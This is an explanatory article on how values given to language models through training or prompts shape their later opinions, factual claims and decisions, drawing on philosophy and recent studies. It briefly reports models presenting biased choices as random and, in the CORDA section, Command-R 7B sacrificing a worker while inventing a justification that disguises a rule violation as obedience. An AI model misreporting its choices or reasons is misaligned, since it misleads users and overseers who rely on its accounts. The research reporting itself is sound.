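# How Values Given to a Language Model Shape Its Later Conclusions

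## What does it mean for a model to draw conclusions from a value?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Developers and users often give such a program values. For example, a company may tell its chatbot to put customers' privacy first, or train it on documents in which kindness to animals leads to good outcomes. The chatbot's replies then change in ways nobody specified. If a model is instructed that "animal suffering matters as much as human suffering", its replies might change in several ways, only some of which follow from that value. It might condemn a farming method that the instruction doesn't mention, argue for environmentalism, or give a higher probability that crabs feel pain. It might also suggest lentils instead of lamb when a user asks for a dinner recipe.

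The instruction about animals is a value premise, a statement about what matters or what ought to be done that someone gives a model in a prompt or through training. A downstream conclusion is an opinion, factual claim or choice that the premise did not state but that changes because of it. Many downstream conclusions are apparent beliefs, meaning claims that a model's replies present as its own view, whether or not the model really believes them. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of research that gives psychological tests to models, similarly uses "values" to mean systematic patterns in a model's responses, without claiming that a psychological state underlies them.

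### Where a value enters a model

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. As Ye and colleagues explain, it computes a probability for each candidate next token:

P(next token | text so far) = f(text so far; θ)

The text so far includes the prompt and whatever the model has already written. θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. So a value can affect what the model writes next either through training, which changes θ, or by appearing in the text.

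Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in vast numbers of books, articles and websites. Developers don't usually try to teach values at this stage, but the text comes from people who have values, and keeping track of those people helps the model predict what they write. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and stylistic habits that persist across one speaker's documents. On its account, later training builds the assistant's persona (the character its replies express) from fragments of many speakers, and the assistant inherits whatever values those fragments contain.

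Developers may then use midtraining, in which the model trains on additional ordinary-looking documents before it learns from example conversations. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used this kind of training to give a model something close to the animal premise. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on a few thousand synthetic documents, such as institutional reports and policy papers. The documents presented animal welfare as something that competent institutions take into account, and many included the claim that helpful, honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. None contained an instruction to care about animals.

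Developers then turn the model into an assistant through post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the methods usually used, which are fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. A value can enter here through example replies. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also tried this, training a model on questions about animals paired with compassionate answers. On a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, it scored 40%, while the model trained on documents scored 77%. The comparison is uneven, since the documents supplied 5.12 million relevant tokens and the answers only 0.19 million. The experiment also started from a version of Llama that could already hold conversations, so it only approximates midtraining. After 5,000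 examples of ordinary instruction training, both models scored about 52%.

Later training matters as well as how the model acquired a value. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) fine-tuned copies of a model that had been midtrained to have compassion for animals. General helpfulness examples reduced its score on English questions from 60% to 36%. With coding examples, the score rose to 65%, which is not a statistically significant change.

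A model can also be given a value after training, through a prompt. The system prompt contains standing instructions, usually from the developer or operator, and comes before the user's message. Neither changes θ, but the effect can still be large. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) points out that an explicit request can bring out a persona that a model rarely shows by default. Prompts are useful for studying what follows from a value because they state the premise in words. Training data seldom state it separately from other claims. The synthetic documents about animals, for example, mixed a value with factual claims about efficiency, innovation and the character of AI systems.

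### From a value to a verdict

Aristotle, in *De Motu Animalium, Chapter 7*, asks why thought sometimes ends in action and sometimes doesn't. His answer uses pairs of premises. I need a covering, a coat is a covering, so I need a coat. The premises of action, he writes, are "of the good and of the possible". Philosophers call this pattern the practical syllogism, and the animal premise fits it like this:

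1. Animal suffering matters as much as human suffering.
2. Castrating piglets without pain relief causes them severe pain, and pain relief would cost little.
3. So castrating piglets without pain relief is wrong.

Line 2 is the bridging fact, the factual premise that connects a general value to a verdict on a case. Strictly, the argument also needs the common view that it would be wrong to cause a person that much pain to save a small sum. Line 1 only compares animals with humans, so someone who cared about neither could accept it. With the common view added, the verdict follows, and anyone who rejects the verdict has to give up one of the premises. If the farmer does use an anaesthetic, line 2 is false of that farm and the argument doesn't apply there.

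People rarely state every step between a value and a conclusion. Aristotle noticed that a man who thinks walking is good for men doesn't stop to consider that he is a man. A model's reply may likewise go straight from "animal suffering matters" to "this practice is wrong", and we can't tell from the reply alone whether the model used a bridging fact to get there.

It is debatable what the conclusion of a practical syllogism is. Aristotle says it is an action. *Is There Anything Logically Distinctive About Practical Syllogisms?* also allows a statement that one should do something, followed at once by the action. A language model may make such a statement and then fail to act on it, for example by condemning factory farming in one conversation and recommending its products in the next.

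### The gap between "is" and "ought"

The verdict doesn't follow from the bridging fact without the value. David Hume made the general point in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He complained that writers on morality move from sentences with "is" to sentences with "ought" and never explain the step. Pigden (2011), in *Hume on Is and Ought*, traces the complaint to a common view in eighteenth-century logic that the conclusion of a valid argument contains only what is already in its premises. A complete description of a piglet's nervous system contains no "ought", so no "ought" follows from it by logic alone.

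That principle is slightly wrong as it stands. The logician Arthur Prior pointed out in 1960 that a true statement stays true when anything is added to it with an "or". If the English commonly drink tea, it follows that either they do so or every New Zealander should be shot, and that conclusion contains a moral claim. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Gillian Russell's book of that name, describes his own repair, which relies on the fact that the moral half of Prior's sentence doesn't affect the argument's validity. The argument is just as valid if that half is replaced with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs".

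Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* proves a version of the rule by another method. Roughly, the proof holds all the facts fixed and varies only which possible worlds count as ideal. True descriptive sentences stay true, but a sentence about what ought to be done can become false, and when it can, the facts don't entail it. Her theorem makes an exception for cases where the premises don't allow this variation.

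Similar reasoning works in the other direction, which is the part most relevant to language models. A value alone can't support a factual claim such as that crabs feel pain. Imagine two worlds in which equal suffering counts equally, but crabs feel pain in only one of them. That premise holds in both worlds, so it neither entails that crabs feel pain nor gives any reason to think so.

There are some exceptions. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", so if farmers ought to spare their animals pain, they must be able to. Russell discusses this principle at length because it also implies that someone who can't do a thing has no duty to do it, which seems to break Hume's rule. The animal premise also assumes, as most people would read it, that some animals suffer, but neither this assumption nor the principle supports a conclusion about crabs in particular.

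A value combined with a verdict about a particular act can imply a factual claim. Vacchablogga's *Deriving an ‘is’ from an ‘ought’* (2024), a post on a philosophy blog, gives the example of someone who holds that utilitarianism is true and that a certain act is right. That person is committed to the factual claim that the act maximises happiness. The same structure allows a more suspicious argument: if crabs feel pain, then boiling them alive is wrong; boiling them alive is fine; so crabs don't feel pain. The argument is valid, but Vacchablogga says it is hard to defend both premises at once. The first makes the ethics of boiling crabs depend on whether they feel pain, so nobody can be sure that boiling them is fine without first settling whether they do. In the post's parody, a man believes he should help others where he can, but also that he needn't give any money away because no charity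 is effective. When somebody shows him evidence of effective charities, he replies that the evidence must be wrong, since otherwise he would have to give.

The post grants one complication, testimony. If a reliable person asserts a moral claim, the listener may learn facts that the speaker must have known to be reliable. A model could in principle treat its instructions this way and infer that whoever wrote the animal premise knows something about animals. It would be drawing that inference from the fact that someone wrote the sentence, and the strength of the inference would depend on who the writer was.

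### Four kinds of result

The changes in the lentils-and-crabs model can't all be justified in the same way. Its verdict on castrating piglets follows from the value it was given, combined with the fact that castration causes them pain.

The turn to environmentalism, an associated value, has no such support. People who worry about animals often worry about forests and rivers too, but the two concerns can conflict, as when conservationists kill an invasive species to protect an ecosystem. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found a related kind of spread. Their training documents dealt only with animals and never mentioned humans, yet the model's replies showed more compassion for humans than those of a control model trained on documents about urban density. Concern for animals doesn't entail greater concern for people, even if the result is easy to welcome.

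If a model becomes more confident that crabs feel pain when the evidence about crabs hasn't changed, that factual shift is unwarranted. Measuring values and facts separately helps here, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh's test partly does this, with one score for considering animals' interests and another for acknowledging evidence of sentience. When Seawell and colleagues gave their compassionate model helpfulness training, the sentience score fell from 83% to 33% along with the overall score. After coding training, it was 75%. These figures rest on few questions, and the score records whether a reply mentions evidence of sentience, not the probability the model assigns to sentience. A value can properly direct a model's attention to crabs and justify handling them gently on a 40% chance that they feel pain, but it can't justify raising that estimate to 60%.

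The change of recipe is a change in conduct, and the model may make it without stating the value. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to pick at random from 100 leisure activities. Most of the models more often picked activities they had rated highly, while presenting the choice as random. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two models from Anthropic, showed no such bias when set to maximum reasoning. Whether a change in conduct is legitimate depends partly on the request. If someone asks for a dinner idea, suggesting lentils answers the request, and the premise plus some facts about meat production could support the choice. If the same person asked for a random draw from a list, favouring lentils would make the answer misleading.

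### Three routes from premise to conclusion

A model might reach any of these results by reasoning. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting well requires reasoning. For example, to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs the method for multiplying such numbers. A model that reasoned from the animal premise would combine it with facts about piglets to reach the verdict, and might drop lamb on similar grounds. It would not change its estimate about crabs, and it would favour environmental protection only where another fact linked this to animals' suffering.

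Or the model might imitate the kind of person who would state the premise. Marks and colleagues develop this idea. On their account, a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant, because only some kinds of character would give that reply to that message. They apply this to a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. The number of states doesn't follow from the bird names, but a speaker from that period would use those names and give that number. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that documents tying compassion to AI assistants made their model more compassionate than documents about animal welfare alone, as this account would predict. A model that imitates animal advocates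 could pick up environmentalism, a preference for foods like lentils, and a readiness to attribute minds to crabs all at once.

The remaining, cruder possibility is that the model matches the wording and tone of the premise, so that talk of animals and suffering draws out more words that usually appear nearby. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call this semantic leakage. They gave GPT-4o the opening "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" and got "eucalyptus leaves". They wrote 109 prompts that each included a concept, such as koalas, and paired each with a control that left it out. They then counted how often the concept was closer in meaning to the test reply than to the control reply. With no leakage, the figure would be 50%. On one measure of similarity, the 13 models scored between 67% and 78%, and Llama models with instruction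 training generally leaked more than those without.

The koala reply could also be a kind of imitation, if the model was trying to portray one coherent man who is obsessed with koalas. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tests this by attaching the stray concept to somebody else. Leakage persisted, and four of the nine models leaked more when the concept belonged to a different person, so its presence in the text was enough. The equivalent for the animal premise would be a user who mentions that her brother thinks animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, and then asks for a recipe for herself. Matching predicts that the recipe will still drift towards lentils, while imitation gives less reason to expect this because neither she nor the assistant holds the view.

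The routes can also overlap. A model that accurately imitates a careful moral philosopher would reason from the premise and request the facts about crabs.

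## Can a model follow a decision rule or moral principle it is given?

It is hard to check whether a model has reasoned correctly from a value like "animal suffering matters", because people disagree about what follows from it. Checking is easier when the model is told how bad each possible mistake would be, because we can then calculate what it should do at any given probability.

Suppose a clinic uses a model to decide which patients to screen for chronic kidney disease. Screening a healthy patient is a false alarm, or false positive, with cost cFP. Failing to screen a sick patient is a miss, or false negative, with cost cFN. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of disease is p, screening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cFP, because it is a mistake only when the patient is healthy. Not screening has an expected cost of p × cFN. So screening is better when

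(1 − p) × cFP < p × cFN

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > cFP / (cFP + cFN)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. It depends only on the ratio of the stated costs. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or 33.3%.

A bet can express the same value. Someone who bets at 2:1 that the patient is ill wins two points if she is and loses one if she isn't. If the probability that she is ill is p, the expected gain is 2p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above one third. "A miss is twice as bad", "act above 33.3%" and "take the bet if 2:1 is good enough" are therefore the same instruction for someone who cares only about the average result. If a miss is r times as bad, the threshold is 1/(r + 1).

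| A miss is this many times as bad as a false alarm | Act if the probability is above | Equivalent bet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | win 2 or lose 1 |
| 4 | 20% | win 4 or lose 1 |
| 9 | 10% | win 9 or lose 1 |
| 19 | 5% | win 19 or lose 1 |

The value premise here is how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, and the bridging fact is the probability of disease. A model that puts the probability at 15% should not screen the patient if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and should screen her if it is nine times as bad, but its estimate should be 15% in both cases.

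### One degree of belief behind sixteen replies

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models these matched instructions in three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's details from a US national health survey and decided whether to screen for kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and decided whether to vote a particular player out. In the third, it forecast the results of social science experiments, such as whether people who read about a stock market rally would rate the fortunes of blue-collar workers higher than people who read about Verizon's phone network would.

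Each domain had 500 cases, and each model got 16 prompts about every case. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, one as a number, one as a range and one on a five-point verbal scale. Another asked for a decision without giving a rule. The other twelve covered the four rows of the table above, with each row phrased once as a threshold, once as a bet and once as a ratio of costs.

Smolin and Wilder then tested whether one number per case could account for all 16 replies. They called this number z and interpreted it as the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill, the player is a werewolf, or the first condition wins. For each yes-or-no decision j they assumed that

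logit P(the model acts) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. They required βⱼ to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes action more likely. A large βⱼ means that the model switches sharply from not acting to acting as z rises, and a small one means that its choices are noisy. The formula for the numerical reports makes them average z, which ties z to the ordinary probability scale.

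After fitting these formulas on one set of cases, Smolin and Wilder tested them on new ones. They inferred z from the three likelihood reports alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the reports. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which measures how often the predictions put two replies in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the replies. Scores for weaker models were much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers or using more flexible curves did not noticeably improve the predictions.

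These predictions relied on having seen the same kinds of prompt before. In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two of the phrasings, for example thresholds and costs, and used it to predict replies to the third. To make this possible they replaced the separate constants with shared ones and put the stated threshold τⱼ into the formula:

logit P(the model acts) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τⱼ)]

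They also tested the formula's predictions on a domain that had not been used to fit it, and on a new phrasing in a new domain. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked choices almost perfectly and explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, they were much less accurate than before. So how a strong model handles bets about werewolves can largely be predicted from how it handles costs in kidney screening, as one would expect if it converts each instruction into a threshold and compares its belief with that threshold.

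### Being predictable and obeying the rule

A model's choices can be predictable even if it doesn't follow the threshold it is given. If a prompt sets the threshold at 20% but the model reliably acts only above 40%, a single degree of belief will still predict its choices very well. To measure how closely each model followed the threshold, Smolin and Wilder used the first formula to find the value of z at which the model was equally likely to act or not, and compared it with the stated threshold.

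Smolin and Wilder plotted three models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came closest to the stated thresholds. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B, two smaller open models, strayed further, and their thresholds depended on the phrasing even though the payoffs were identical. Models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since a person who dislikes risk might do the same, but it means the wording changed the rule these models followed. Such effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra.

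The study can't fully separate a change in the decision rule from a change in the probability estimate, because the prompts that asked for a probability mentioned no costs. If a model raised its estimate of kidney disease because missing a case had a high cost, the analysis would record an unusually low threshold and an unchanged belief.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* does look at both together, and its results are less encouraging. In this January 2026 study, models answered difficult exam questions and could abstain, knowing the penalty for a wrong answer. By the same formula, if a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns nothing, a penalty of nine points makes answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence. Larger penalties barely changed the confidence the models reported, which is correct, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But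 the models' choices barely changed either. They kept answering when they should have abstained, and their average scores became strongly negative under high penalties. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

The two results may differ because Smolin and Wilder tested some newer models, or because the tasks differed. Recommending for or against screening is an ordinary answer, but abstaining means giving no answer, and chatbots' training generally rewards answers. A model that follows the costs it is given in a medical example may not follow them in an exam.

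A model that always applies its decision rule correctly can still decide the same case differently on different runs, because its probability estimate can change while it reasons. For 30 cases in each domain, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had just written. Two runs of one model could therefore read the same patient's details, apply the same 20% threshold correctly and reach opposite decisions. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers that followed another, so the estimate didn't depend only on the reasoning just written.

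### Rules that use "must" and "may"

Most values reach a model as sentences, and the model then has to work out what words like "must" permit. Logicians call this deontic reasoning, or reasoning about obligation, permission and prohibition. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested it with short items in which the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if you don't have to attend a meeting, it follows that you may stay away. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 84% of the 640 single-premise items right, and 97% when the prompt included one solved example of each pattern. On two-premise arguments, it scored 78% without examples and 92% with them.

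GPT-4o's oddest mistakes involved the step from "must" to "may". If you must do something, you may do it, but GPT-4o accepted this only 57% of the time. It always accepted the logically equivalent claim that if you may not do something, then it isn't true that you must. The test's wording is partly to blame. One question is whether "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o replied that "can choose to" suggests the matter is optional, and many English speakers would agree.

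The correct answer to another type of item is disputed. In standard deontic logic, "You must post the letter" implies "You must post the letter or burn it", because a true sentence stays true when a second half is added with "or", as in Arthur Prior's argument. Most people find the inference absurd, and Ozeki and colleagues marked it as invalid. GPT-4o gave the expected answer on 40% of these items at first and on all of them after seeing examples. But the examples included the letter inference and its expected answer, so GPT-4o may only have learned the test's convention.

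The models also had trouble with arguments of this form: if Mia is a first-year student, she must submit assignments; she isn't a first-year student; so she needn't submit assignments. The conclusion doesn't follow, since second-year students may have to submit assignments too. A model could easily make the same mistake with a real value. If it were told that farmers must stun any animal that can suffer, and that oysters can't suffer, it might conclude that farmers needn't stun oysters, even if some other rule requires it.

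Real rulebooks are much longer. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks that require applying US tax law, airline baggage policies, immigration rules or state housing law. In one, the model must decide whether the tax statute implies that "Alice's total exemption for 2015 under Section 151(a) is equal to $4000". Models either answered directly or translated the rules and facts into a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, that computed the answer.

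On subsets that the researchers picked for difficulty, the best result for calculating tax was 44.4%, from OpenAI's o3. Results depended heavily on the format. On hard baggage cases, o3 scored 38% when it answered directly, 19% when it had to write a program unaided, and 91% when it saw example programs first. The baggage rules were the same each time, so the lower scores can't simply mean that o3 was unable to apply them. The subsets are small, with 35 tax calculations and 80 baggage cases, and the models date from 2025.

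The errors are more informative than the totals because they show where the reasoning from rule to verdict fails. Dou and colleagues examined cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. With example programs, 97% of the housing errors came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the most common error, at 42%, was choosing the right rule but getting a fact wrong, such as a person's filing status. All the baggage errors were numerical. In terms of the practical syllogism, a model can start from the wrong premise, supply a false bridging fact, or get both right and still miscalculate. Finding the rule is a separate skill, and better tools can help with it. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) let models look up statutes as needed, which improved the best results on the hard subsets but often made weaker models worse at numerical tasks.

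### Moral principles in order of priority

Following a moral principle, unlike applying tax law, sometimes requires a model to do something it has learned to avoid. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave ten small and medium-sized models ranked lists of moral rules and told the models to follow them strictly. One ranking put minimising harm to humans first, then harm to animals, then harm to robots. Another began with a ban on direct physical harm. The models applied the rankings to 90 dilemmas about subjects such as runaway trolleys, medicine and scarce resources.

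In four of the dilemmas, sacrificing one person saves five. Under the ranking that minimises harm, the rule requires the sacrifice in all four. When this meant pulling a lever to divert a trolley onto a track with one person on it, all ten models did so in over 90% of runs. When it meant pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, nine of the ten declined in more than half of runs. Compliance fell sharply when the rule required throwing someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat or killing a healthy patient for his organs.

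The models applied the rule to the lever, so they could evidently do the arithmetic. Singh and colleagues attribute the change to safety training, which teaches models to avoid replies that involve direct harm. This is plausible, though they didn't compare models before and after such training. People also find pushing worse than pulling a lever, and the models could have learned this from human writing. Either way, the models already had other values that conflicted with the one in the prompt. Few developers would want a chatbot to recommend killing patients because a prompt ranked harms in a certain order, and Singh and colleagues say their test shouldn't count as an argument for letting users override safety behaviour.

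Over the whole set, between 14.0% and 27.4% of each model's choices were wrong both with and without the instructions. The instructions changed about half of all choices from wrong to right, ranging from 47% for Command-R 7B to 60% for Mistral Small 24B. But they raised the models' average scores for satisfying the ranking by 0.013 to 0.050 out of 1. That is surprisingly little for so many corrections, so the overall size of the effect is uncertain, though the contrast between the lever and the footbridge doesn't depend on it.

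In a dilemma about a fire in a tall building, Command-R 7B had to choose between a maintenance worker and four prototype robots. Its instructions were to prioritize preventing harm to humans over preventing harm to robots. It chose to push the worker off the ledge, explaining that the robots could help rescue humans in the future. It kept the priority on humans but added a claim that nothing in the scenario supported, which made a clear violation look like obedience. Models can also misreport the reasons for their choices, so the explanation may not reflect how Command-R 7B reached its decision.

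### Accepting an argument because its conclusion sounds right

Belief bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is plausible. This bias would matter a great deal when a model reasons from values it is given. The model could accept that caring about animals leads to environmentalism because the two views sound related. It could also reject a valid argument about what its user should eat because the conclusion is unwelcome.

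Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 short arguments. This one is invalid, although its conclusion is true:

- All flowers need water.
- Roses need water.
- Therefore roses are flowers.

Poddar and colleagues tested models on some arguments that were invalid but had true conclusions, such as that roses are flowers. Hardly anyone would accept the same argument with "mice" in place of "roses" and "insects" in place of "flowers". Other arguments were valid but had false conclusions, for example that whales walk, because all mammals walk and whales are mammals. They measured belief bias as a model's accuracy when logic and plausibility agree, minus its accuracy when they conflict. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points. It was under 2 points for the four most accurate models,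 including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B, and 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

The largest gaps probably exaggerate the bias. Half the arguments used made-up words, like "All blargs are zimons", and Poddar and colleagues counted their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 arguments in which logic and plausibility supposedly agree are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in which they conflict. A program that always answered "incorrect" would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a 52-point gap that has nothing to do with belief. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, recognising only 16% of the valid arguments. The small gaps among the most accurate models are more trustworthy, because models that get nearly everything right have little room for bias.

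A 2026 competition avoided the problem by using 960 arguments balanced across the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes one entry and reports that the scoring divided each system's accuracy by a penalty that grew with its bias.

Ozeki and colleagues found a similar effect in reasoning about obligations. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 94% on single-premise items that fit common sense, 87% on items that use nonsense words, and 72% on items that contradict common sense, such as those starting from "It is not obligatory to care for your children". But Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, did best on the items that contradict common sense.

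Writing out the steps doesn't reliably help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that reasoned step by step about an invalid argument for the conclusion that no birds are cows, and called the argument a classic example of valid deduction. The longer reasoning that newer models do before replying may work better. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models give up a conclusion when they learn of an exception, just as a model should withdraw its verdict on castrating piglets if it learns that the farmer uses an anaesthetic. Models showed a significant bias towards the earlier conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, but extended thinking suppressed this bias in Qwen3-32B.

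### Premises without numbers

All these tests need correct answers to score against, so they use premises precise enough to determine them. "Animal suffering matters as much as human suffering" isn't that precise. Suppose a cook asks whether to stun a crab before boiling it, and the model puts the probability that crabs feel pain at 40%. If boiling a crab that can feel pain is nine times as bad as stunning one that can't, the threshold is 10% and the cook should stun it. If it is only half as bad, because stunning is slow and expensive, the threshold is 67% and the cook doesn't need to. The premise counts equal suffering equally, but it doesn't specify how much a crab would suffer or how to weigh that against the cook's time, so two models could give opposite advice without either misapplying the value.

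Researchers can test vaguer premises by grading a model's reasoning and leaving the verdict open. *MoReBench* (2025) includes 150 scenarios in which a model must reason within one of five ethical theories, such as Kant's ethics of duty or Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges acts by the happiness they produce. Experts in moral philosophy wrote a checklist of at least 20 points for each scenario, including considerations a good answer should identify, and another model marked the replies against it. The tested models did better with some theories, including Kant's and Bentham's, than with others. A checklist can reward a model for noticing a relevant consideration, such as a crab's pain, but the marks still depend on the experts' view of what the theory implies, and experts may disagree.

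Another approach is to test whether a model notices that a value is incomplete. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes prompts that state how bad each kind of error would be, and versions that replace one of these statements with an irrelevant administrative detail of the same length, so that both versions look equally specific. A model cannot calculate a threshold without the missing information, so if it still gives a confident verdict, it must have supplied a value of its own.

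## Which other values and opinions follow from one stated in a prompt?

If a prompt tells a model only to obey all rules and laws, it doesn't specify how much the model should value tradition, adventure or wealth, but the model will still answer questions about them. Psychologists know a good deal about which values people tend to hold together, so researchers can check whether the model's answers follow the same pattern.

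### Schwartz's circle of values

Much of this research uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose current version arranges 19 values in a circle. Neighbouring values serve compatible motives, and opposite values conflict. For example, self-direction (independence of thought and action) is compatible with stimulation (the pursuit of novelty), and both conflict with conformity. On one of the circle's two main axes, openness to change is opposite conservation, meaning attachment to order and the status quo. On the other, self-enhancement, which includes power, is opposite self-transcendence, which includes benevolence and universalism. The animal premise would probably belong near universalism, which covers the welfare of all people and of nature.

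Much evidence supports the theory. Researchers have tested it in nearly 100 countries, according to *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024). People's priorities differ, but those who prioritize one value tend to prioritize compatible values too. In most societies, people rank care for close others high and dominance low.

The circle describes people, though, and isn't a rule of logic. Someone can love both obeying rules and skydiving without contradicting themselves. Reasoning can justify part of the pattern. If pursuing novelty often leads people to break rules, someone who puts rules first has a reason to put novelty lower. There is no equally good argument for linking neighbouring values, because a person who cares about obeying the law may have no interest in their family's customs. A model that moves from rules to tradition is therefore adding an associated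 value, much as it would be if it moved from animal welfare to environmentalism.

### Anchoring a model to one value

Rozen and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, the questionnaire that psychologists use to measure these values in people. It has 57 short descriptions of people, three for each value, and the respondent rates each from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). One prompt contained only the rating instructions. Another, the value anchor, added "Answer as a person that is" and a phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws". The phrases came from a different questionnaire, so the models couldn't choose ratings just by matching the wording. Three more prompts added a name, some demographic details or a short character sketch. Each model answered the questionnaire 300 times with each prompt.

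The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. They calculated how strongly each pair of values correlated across the 300 runs, then plotted the 19 values as points on a plane, with strongly correlated values close together. Human answers plotted this way form a rough circle in the order Schwartz predicted. The researchers rotated and shifted each model's plot to fit the human one and added up the squared distances between matching points, so a perfect match would score 0.

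| Prompt | Distance from the human pattern, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.42–0.92 |
| Name | 0.12–0.71 |
| Demographic details | 0.15–0.75 |
| Character sketch | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.10–0.23 |

With the plain prompt, the models either gave nearly the same answers every time or answered questions about the same value inconsistently. The poor match is hard to interpret when a model gives nearly the same answers 300 times, because there is hardly any variation to correlate, whether or not the model's values fit together.

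The anchored models behaved much more like people. To find out why, Rozen and colleagues lined up the results so that the anchored value always came first, then looked at how the other scores changed around the circle. Values next to the anchor scored almost as high as the anchor, and values on the far side scored lowest. A sine wave fitted the scores well for every model except Gemma 2 9B.

Suppose the fit were exact, so that a value at angle d from the anchor scored a + b cos d. With anchors at even intervals around the circle, a little trigonometry gives

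correlation between two values = cos(angle between them)

Neighbouring values are about 19° apart on the circle, so their correlation would be 0.95. It would be 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites. If each anchor raises its neighbours and lowers its opposites, the combined results from all the anchors are bound to reproduce the human circle. The curve around a single anchor is the informative result, because the prompt didn't mention the other 18 values.

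Imitation easily explains this curve. The prompt asked the model to answer as a certain kind of person, and a good imitation of someone devoted to rules would probably include some respect for tradition. An instruction like "Obey all rules and laws", which doesn't ask the model to imitate anyone, might affect other values less, but Rozen and colleagues didn't test one.

### From values to opinions

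Values only help predict opinions if they carry over to questions about particular issues. Kang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Values to Opinions*, made an early attempt to test this by training models on whole sets of priorities. They used an older version of Schwartz's theory, which has ten values, and took their profiles from 54,763 people in the European Social Survey. They sorted these people into 100 groups with similar values, added an average profile for each of 28 countries, and fine-tuned a copy of LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model, for each of the 128 profiles.

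The training material was arguments labeled with the values they appeal to. The copy learned to put "I would say" before an argument if the profile scored at least 3 out of 6 on every value in it, and "I would not say" otherwise. In a second exercise, the copy learned to rate how well the values in each argument described it.

Kang and colleagues then asked the copies survey questions about trust, well-being, politics and democracy, and compared their answers with those of the people who had the same profile. With every answer rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the trained copies had a mean squared error of 0.099, compared with 0.137 to 0.221 for models that received the profile in a prompt. Based on the square roots of these errors, a typical miss was about 31% of the scale for the trained copies and 37% for the best prompted model, so training helped, but the predictions were still rough. On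 questions about democracy, the trained copies did worse than the same model with a detailed prompt (a mean squared error of 0.140 against 0.072).

This isn't surprising, because opinions depend on facts as well as values. Two people with identical values could trust their politicians to different degrees because one lives in a more corrupt country, and a list of ten scores doesn't include that information.

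The study also tested behaviour, though only indirectly, and the trained copies had an error of 0.071, barely below the 0.073 of the best prompted model. Kang and colleagues asked the models whether they would act as someone did in an everyday scenario, then compared the answers with the value scores in the profile rather than with what anyone had actually done.

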